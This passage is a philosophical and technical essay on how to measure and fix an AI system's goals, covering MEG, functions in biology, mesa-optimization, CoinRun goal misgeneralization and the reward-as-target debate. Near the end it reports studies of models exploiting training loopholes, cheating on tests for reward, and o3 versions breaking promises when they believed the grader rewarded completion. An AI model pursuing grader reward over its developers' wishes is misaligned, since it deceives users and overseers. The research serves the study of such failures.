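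For several decisions, we add up the terms before choosing β. Suppose U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best β is then ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, and MEG is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. For our mouse that goes the right way 90% of the time, β is ln 3 and MEG is 0.53 bits per choice, which gives the saving of 53 bits over 100 choices.

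MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score has several properties:

- Adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, makes no difference. Without the search for the best β, doubling the utilities would make the same mouse seem more goal-directed.
- The score is 0 for uniformly random behaviour, and reaches its maximum of log n per decision if the policy is the only best one or the only worst one. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.
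- The score is 0 for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect.
- If the decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome. The score therefore can't tell us which of the two is the end and which is the means.

One test of the score used a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it one square towards the cliff. As the program chose more of its moves at random, the score fell towards zero.

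In a second experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the task got easier, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. They also let a small neural network search for whatever utility function over positions gave the highest score, which is a mild case of choosing the target after the fact. That score stayed high because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behavior better than the one the program was built to maximize.

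MEG also compares the goal with uniform guessing, whereas predictive leverage compares it with the best description that assumes no goal. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right 90% of the time out of habit still scores 0.53 bits. Even the lectern can get the maximum score. Suppose we say that it could stay, move left or move right, and that its utility depends on its position. It always stays, so it scores log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits per step. If we say that it can only stay, it scores log₂ 1 = 0. We would have to justify the list of options before the score meant anything.

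### Limiting the utility functions

The score becomes useless if the utility function is allowed to depend on what the system does. Take the lamp robot, whose table was filled in by coin tosses, and give it its indicator utility function. As β grows, the model's predictions approach certainty, so the robot's score approaches 1 bit per decision, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that finds its cheese nine times out of ten scores about half that.

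MacDermott and colleagues recognize that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. They suggest either measuring goals only over variables that exclude the system's actions or penalizing complicated functions. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions left, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. An observer who commits to these three beforehand can easily find that none of them predicts what the mouse does.

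Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, limit the class in another way, by considering how many reward functions a policy suits rather than whether it suits one. They first take the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They then divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing a policy at random. For the robot that could roll into a cupboard or a hall with three doors, the hall was the better choice in three out of four random rankings of the final states, but a random policy goes there only half the time. Any policy that uses the hall therefore scores 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and any that uses the cupboard scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

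The indicator function doesn't undermine the ratio here, because it is only one of a great many reward functions. But a robot that really had the goal of being in the cupboard, and overcame every obstacle to get there, would still score 0.5. The ratio measures whether a policy looks like the pursuit of a typical goal, not whether the system has a goal.

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones in 10,000 small random environments. The best clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state less often. They then trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models, and it could distinguish models trained on one word fragment per text from models trained on every fragment. This difference in training is evidence about goals only if sparser training makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment assumes.

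### Whether the restriction is arbitrary

Every method so far needs someone to restrict the class of goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this restriction is an arbitrary choice. Under the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For example, a person's stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it.

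Their argument about goals is close to the original objection. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. They also point to a reward of zero for everything, which is the constant utility function again. We can exclude such goals by preferring simple ones or by using maximum entropy, but then our answer depends on a principle we added ourselves. They mention usefulness for prediction as one possible way to choose a frame, and leave open which ways are defensible.

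Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG in particular. They replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so nothing it does is better or worse than anything else, and its best behaviour looks like random behaviour. They make the same objection using a mouse in a maze with no cheese, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

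These cases are less damaging than they sound. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the third property in the list above may already deal with the stone, since the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese. They are less sure about the black hole, but the formula gives a score of exactly 0 if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, because both turns then have the same utility and π_β is uniform for every β. A mouse's turns in such a maze are no evidence that it wants a black hole, so 0 is the right score. That score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the desire, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against reading a low score that way.

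Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese for another piece or a nut, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

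Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a paper on when a group counts as a single agent. One of their examples is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximizes reward, but we can predict the pair's behavior by assuming that together they maximize it.

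In their framework, a variable is an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function however the rest of the system works. A constant utility function therefore makes every variable an agent, including the position of the cheese as well as the mouse. They observe that treating every variable as an agent in this way produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in how the rest of the system works would change its behaviour.

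This requirement excludes the lectern, which stays put under any rules. But as stated, it doesn't exclude a constant utility function, because a machine that pointlessly changed its habits whenever its surroundings changed would still count as a non-trivial agent with that function. We also have to ask whether we could have predicted the changes from a goal named beforehand.

### What a defender of predictive leverage can say

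A defender can agree that leverage depends on a frame and still deny that all answers are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame, but a speed limit refers to speed relative to the road, so it doesn't matter that the car is stationary relative to its passenger. Once someone has specified the variables, the allowed goals and the rival descriptions for comparison, the number of bits a goal saves no longer depends on the observer. The same was true of the economists' tests, where Selten's measure gave no credit to a theory that allowed every outcome.

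Some disagreements about frames also fade with more evidence. Suppose one observer needs 5 bits to state that the mouse wants cheese, and another, who describes the world in very different terms, needs 200. After 100 choices with the cheese moving from side to side, assuming the goal has saved 53 bits compared with guessing or assuming a habit, so only the first observer should accept it. After 1,000 choices it has saved about 530, so both should. Assuming that the lectern has a desire never saves any bits, so even an observer who could state that desire in one bit should not accept it.

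This answer works only if we limit the rival descriptions. If a rival can be any program, it can include a planner and a goal, and the advantage of assuming a goal then stops growing. Looking for the best rival systematically may help. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book of Dennett's essays, points to a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal's statistics as well as the patterns in the signal allow. But if that model contained something that worked like a goal, we would have to decide whether it still counted as a description without one.

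I think the defender does best to give up the claim that leverage is the same for everyone, including Martians with unlimited computing power.

This still leaves a factual claim that, for a predictor with given information and computing power, assuming a particular goal saves a specific number of bits or amount of computation. The claim can be false, but it is true of the chess computer in the Game of Life for any predictor that can't track trillions of cells.

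A defender can also ask for predictions about changes that haven't happened yet. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on finding agents in causal models, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so assuming that its goal is to reduce the flow leads to a wrong prediction. A mouse that wants cheese should change its route when we move the walls, and we can predict the new route beforehand.

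Even this test depends on what we count as the system. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

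## Hearts, frogs and trained agents: fixing the target by what produced the system

The thermostat in *Discovering Agents* counted as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Philosophers of biology use origins in a similar way to decide what an organ is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound that doctors find useful. Someone free to choose a target after examining hearts could choose either effect. Yet nearly everyone would say that a heart is for pumping, even if it has stopped.

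### Why hearts are there

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *Functional explanation* presents his account as requiring both that the thing is there because it has the effect and that the effect results from the thing being there. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, since only the pumping explains why hearts are there.

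These conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a pebble in a stream props up a rock, and the current would wash the pebble away if the rock were gone. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, so Wright's account gives it the function of doing so, which seems wrong.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) avoids this result by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. Your heart exists because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept them alive long enough to have children with similar hearts. The pebble isn't a copy of anything, so it has no function in this sense. Philosophers call these selected-effect functions, and Karen Neander was another main defender of the account.

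Your ancestors' hearts thumped as well as pumped, so we need a way to tell which effect helped keep them alive. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this kind of problem with a toy that sorts balls through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. But a small red ball would also get through, and a large green one would not, so the toy sorts by size, not colour. Similarly, your ancestors would have survived with a silent heart that pumped, but not with a thumping heart that didn't pump.

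A heart's selected-effect function is fixed before its first beat, so nothing the heart does later can change it. The heart can also fail at that function. As Millikan points out, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. An indicator function chosen after the fact would instead give a heart that stops a score of 1 for stopping. A trait can even fail at its function most of the time. Most mating displays may attract no mate, but animals still perform them because some past displays did.

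Defining purpose by what a system tends to do makes it harder to allow for failure. Wright counted behaviour as goal-directed partly because it tends to bring about the goal, and Millikan objects that any rule about how strong the tendency must be would be arbitrary. We would also have to specify the conditions in which the tendency should appear. A mouse tends to run away from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. "Normal conditions" can't mean the average conditions for mice, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, where the last mouse would mainly tend to explode. Millikan thinks we have to refer to something like the conditions in which running away helped earlier mice survive. This could also help with the problem Flint's readers had of choosing a basin of attraction without picking the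 one that gives the desired answer.

Copying can't explain what a new invention is for. Millikan therefore allows derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. A can opener with an entirely new design is for opening cans because its designer made it for that, even if it never opens one.

Several philosophers, including Wright, objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that the definition is like the discovery that water is H₂O, which people did not need to know to recognize water. It isn't meant to capture what people have in mind when they use the word "function".

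### What a frog snaps at

A frog snaps at passing flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and most of these were edible insects where frogs evolved. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the snap is for catching flies, but a success if it is for catching small, dark, moving things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which description is right, because both fit every meal that frogs' ancestors ate. The problem matters most to philosophers who try to explain what a thought is about by appealing to the function of the system that produces or uses it. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that they can't attribute determinate functions to those systems.

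Sober's test gives a partial answer. Catching pale insects would have fed the frog's ancestors, but catching dark specks of grit would not, so food explains why snapping spread. But the frog's visual cells could help only by responding to how things look, and they would have been useless if they had ignored small, dark, moving things. Millikan favours food as the answer because the systems that use the signal need it, while Neander favoured appearance because responding to it is the visual system's own job.

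So an observer still has some choice about how to describe the target, but much less than with a target chosen after the fact. A frog that snaps at a large, pale, motionless card has failed on either description. "Flies or pellets" isn't a candidate, because no frog's ancestor gained anything from swallowing a pellet. "Flies until 2036 and pellets afterwards" fits every past meal, but it isn't a candidate either, because the date played no part in feeding the frog's ancestors.

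### Swampman

A harder case for these theories is Swampman, an imaginary creature that the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. In the version in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, lightning strikes in the Florida Everglades and, by coincidence, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson forms. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's, but it isn't a copy of earlier hearts in the required sense, because nothing about them caused it to exist. If functions depend on history, Swampman's heart has no function. The paper reports an informal survey in which this problem was the main reason sympathetic colleagues rejected the theory that bases the content of thoughts on such functions.

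Millikan discusses a similar double of the reader, accepts that its heart has no function, and compares it to fool's gold. Feedback mechanisms and well-adapted parts are good evidence of a function, because in practice nothing so complex arises without the right history. But they are only evidence, as red litmus paper is evidence of acid. If the double's heart stopped pumping, this would not count as a failure, because there is nothing the heart was supposed to do.

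This is a reasonable answer to what Swampman's heart is for, but a less convincing one to what Swampman is trying to do. If he were thirsty and someone moved his glass to another room, he would go and look for it. Assuming that he wanted water would help an observer predict this as much as it would for Davidson. What a system is for can therefore differ from what it pursues.

### Whether selection needs a target

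A critic might say that this only moves the problem. If a heart gets its target from natural selection, natural selection seems to need a target too, and somebody could choose that target after the fact.

But selection can happen without any target. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, 2026) describes Darwinian selection as based on heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. For a trait to have a function, the differences in success must also result from something the trait does. Suppose 1% of the horses in a population have heritable stripes that keep biting flies away, and so leave 10% more offspring than plain horses. After 100 generations, more than 99% of the horses will be striped, without anyone having ranked striped horses above plain ones.

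The claim that stripes are for keeping flies away is then a claim about why they spread, and it can be false. They might have spread by chance, or because they helped the animals recognize each other. Biologists can invent stories about the past, as Gould and Lewontin complained, but those stories don't change what caused the stripes to spread.

Pebbles on a beach meet only some of these conditions. Waves destroy soft pebbles faster than hard ones, so the pebbles that remain are mostly hard. The pebbles vary in hardness, and their hardness explains why some last longer. But pebbles don't have offspring, so there is no inheritance, and the hard pebbles have no function on Millikan's account. If a beach starts with 10 hard pebbles and 90 soft ones, and the waves destroy all but one of the soft ones, the share of hard pebbles rises from 10% to 91%, but there are still only 10 of them.

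Other philosophers think copying is too strict a requirement. Some connections between brain cells may last because of what they do, without producing new connections. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore defends a broader theory in which lasting longer can also give a thing a function. To exclude pebbles, Garson requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement and argues that supporters of the broader theory have no workable account of populations. Pebbles seem to be a problem for Garson's requirement, since they grind against each other and a hard one can wear away a soft one sooner.

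Learning can meet the conditions more easily. A rat in a cage tries various things, happens to pull a lever that delivers food, and then pulls the lever more often. Its behaviour varied, the food caused the change, and the change carried over to later occasions. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network in much the same way. The network tries different actions, and the training program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actions that led to reward more likely.

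### Training objectives and learned objectives

A trained network is in one way a better answer to the objection than a heart, because somebody wrote down the target before training began. Yudkowsky's argument that training would remove circular preferences also relied on this. But the training program uses the written target to adjust the network, and the network may end up pursuing something else.

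*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. Every trained system has a purpose. A system has a goal, in this sense, only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The paper's term "base objective" refers to the objective used in training, and "mesa-objective" refers to the one the network searches with, if any. We can call them the training objective and the learned objective.

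To show how the two can differ, they imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so that reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might then go to either. They also compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue aims of their own, and some decide not to have children.

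Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, which rules out Filan's bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the search was done by its designer, who considered possible tools for the job. Hubinger and colleagues accept that an indicator function fits any behaviour, even a brick's, but see nothing interesting or useful in that. Because their definition depends on internal structure, one system can be an optimizer while another that behaves identically is not.

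This excludes both the twitching robot and the bottle cap. But it doesn't exclude Dewey's O-maximizer, which would search, though possibly for options that satisfy a pointless objective. Search also seems unnecessary for some behaviour that looks goal-directed, such as the frog's snap or the part of AlphaGo that picks good moves without looking ahead. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

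The criterion at least gives investigators something to look for, and they have found something close to it in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had no built-in planner. Researchers located plans in its internal activity, watched them form, and altered them to check that the network's moves changed as expected. It had learned a method resembling a search from both ends of a route at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of the network that represent its tendency to move in each direction, now or later. Showing the network the first position ten times, which gives it extra time to compute, raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7%.

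Changing these plans changes what the network does, so they aren't just labels that an observer added afterwards. But to fully meet the 2019 definition, the network would also need to represent an objective, meaning the standard by which it compares plans.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a real version of the red-door problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

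The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In an ordinary failure, the agent would get stuck or die.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score therefore doesn't by itself show even a moderate interest in coins.

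Langosco and colleagues came up with the target "move right" only after watching the agent. They recognized that "go to the wall" would fit too, and tested the two by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Parts of one agent can also have different targets. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference.

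In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not distinguished the colour from the shape, just as the frog's history had not separated flies from other small, dark, moving things.

Langosco and colleagues used the comparison from *Agents and Devices* to define goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but its movements are more probable for an agent with some goal than for a device. They tested this on artificial routes through a grid. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. One that had memorized a single route and otherwise moved at random had a probability of 0.07. Neither result requires internal search, and the researchers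 stress that their work doesn't demonstrate any.

### Making the targets come apart in training

The obvious remedy is to include training cases that distinguish the intended target from other possible targets. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

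*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such cases may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and only one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the two targets. An agent that pursues the wrong target and earns nothing on those levels loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score can produce that agent. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce it, since that depends on which targets the network learns more easily.

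In the experiments, a simulated mouse navigated mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, having it elsewhere in about 1% of the levels was enough.

They also tested a method that looks for levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and trains on those more often. If an agent ignores the cheese, the method should find levels where doing so loses a lot of reward. They proved that an idealized version prevents goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels. Actual versions were usually more robust than ordinary training, but one did worse in a game with keys and chests because it couldn't estimate the best possible reward accurately.

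Similar problems occur in language models. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes 2026 experiments in which models exploited loopholes in their training environment, and notes that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

### Reward as a target

One possible target, the reward itself, always coincides with the training objective. An agent rewarded only for coins does equally well in training whether it pursues coins or reward. Many people expected advanced agents to pursue reward, as Dewey did when he compared reward maximizers with O-maximizers.

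Alexander Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than setting what an agent values. If someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the computations that recognized the rubbish and moved the robot's arm. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had none. When the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it may have no reason to press it. It may even avoid pressing it, since that could make it stop caring about rubbish.

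Turner also rejects the argument that an agent must pursue reward because training selects for reward. The same argument would imply that people pursue the spread of their genes. And if an agent gets a reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training selects equally for getting the reward and for reaching red things.

An experiment by Google DeepMind (2022) supports Turner's view. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

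But Turner's argument doesn't rule out agents that pursue reward. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about training and rewards, so they can reason about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had overlooked this in the original essay, and that training might well strengthen such reasoning.

There is now evidence that it sometimes does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They asked whether the models followed their developers' wishes or the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers want.

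The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A model saved late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

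The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In preliminary tests, the researchers taught models only one party's preference, and some models inferred that other people shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

They also tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Reversing the beliefs shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. These results apply to the kinds of tasks the researchers tried, and a model might follow the grader as a means to some other end. But they are good evidence that training can make a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about what earns reward. The claim could easily have been false, since a model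 that followed only its developers' wishes would have shifted the other way.

### Being for something and pursuing it

A trained agent's history can fix what it is for, just as a heart's history can. The CoinRun agent is for collecting coins, because the reward for collecting them shaped its weights. A coin would have earned it 10 points wherever it was placed, while moving right would have earned nothing without a coin at the end. So when the agent runs past a coin, it fails, even though its behaviour perfectly fits the target "move right".

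A trained model's history can support two accounts of its purpose if the people who design the reward make a mistake. Suppose they want honest answers but their grader rewards convincing ones. By Millikan's rule for new inventions, the model is for giving honest answers, because its makers intended that. By the rule for copied traits, its persuasive habits are for earning a high score, because training kept them for that reason. Both purposes were settled before the model was used, so neither target was chosen after the fact, but anyone who says what the model is for should specify which history they mean.

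What an agent pursues depends on how it works now. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the CoinRun agent. This "swamp agent" would also run past the coins and through the wall, and we could predict both by assuming that it pursues the right-hand side. But it would have no training history, so ignoring the coins would not be a failure.

An agent's training history is still useful evidence about what it pursues. It suggests a short list of candidates that went together with reward, such as the coin, the wall, the right-hand side and the reward itself. Researchers can write this list before they test the agent, but they have to move the coin to find out which candidate is correct.
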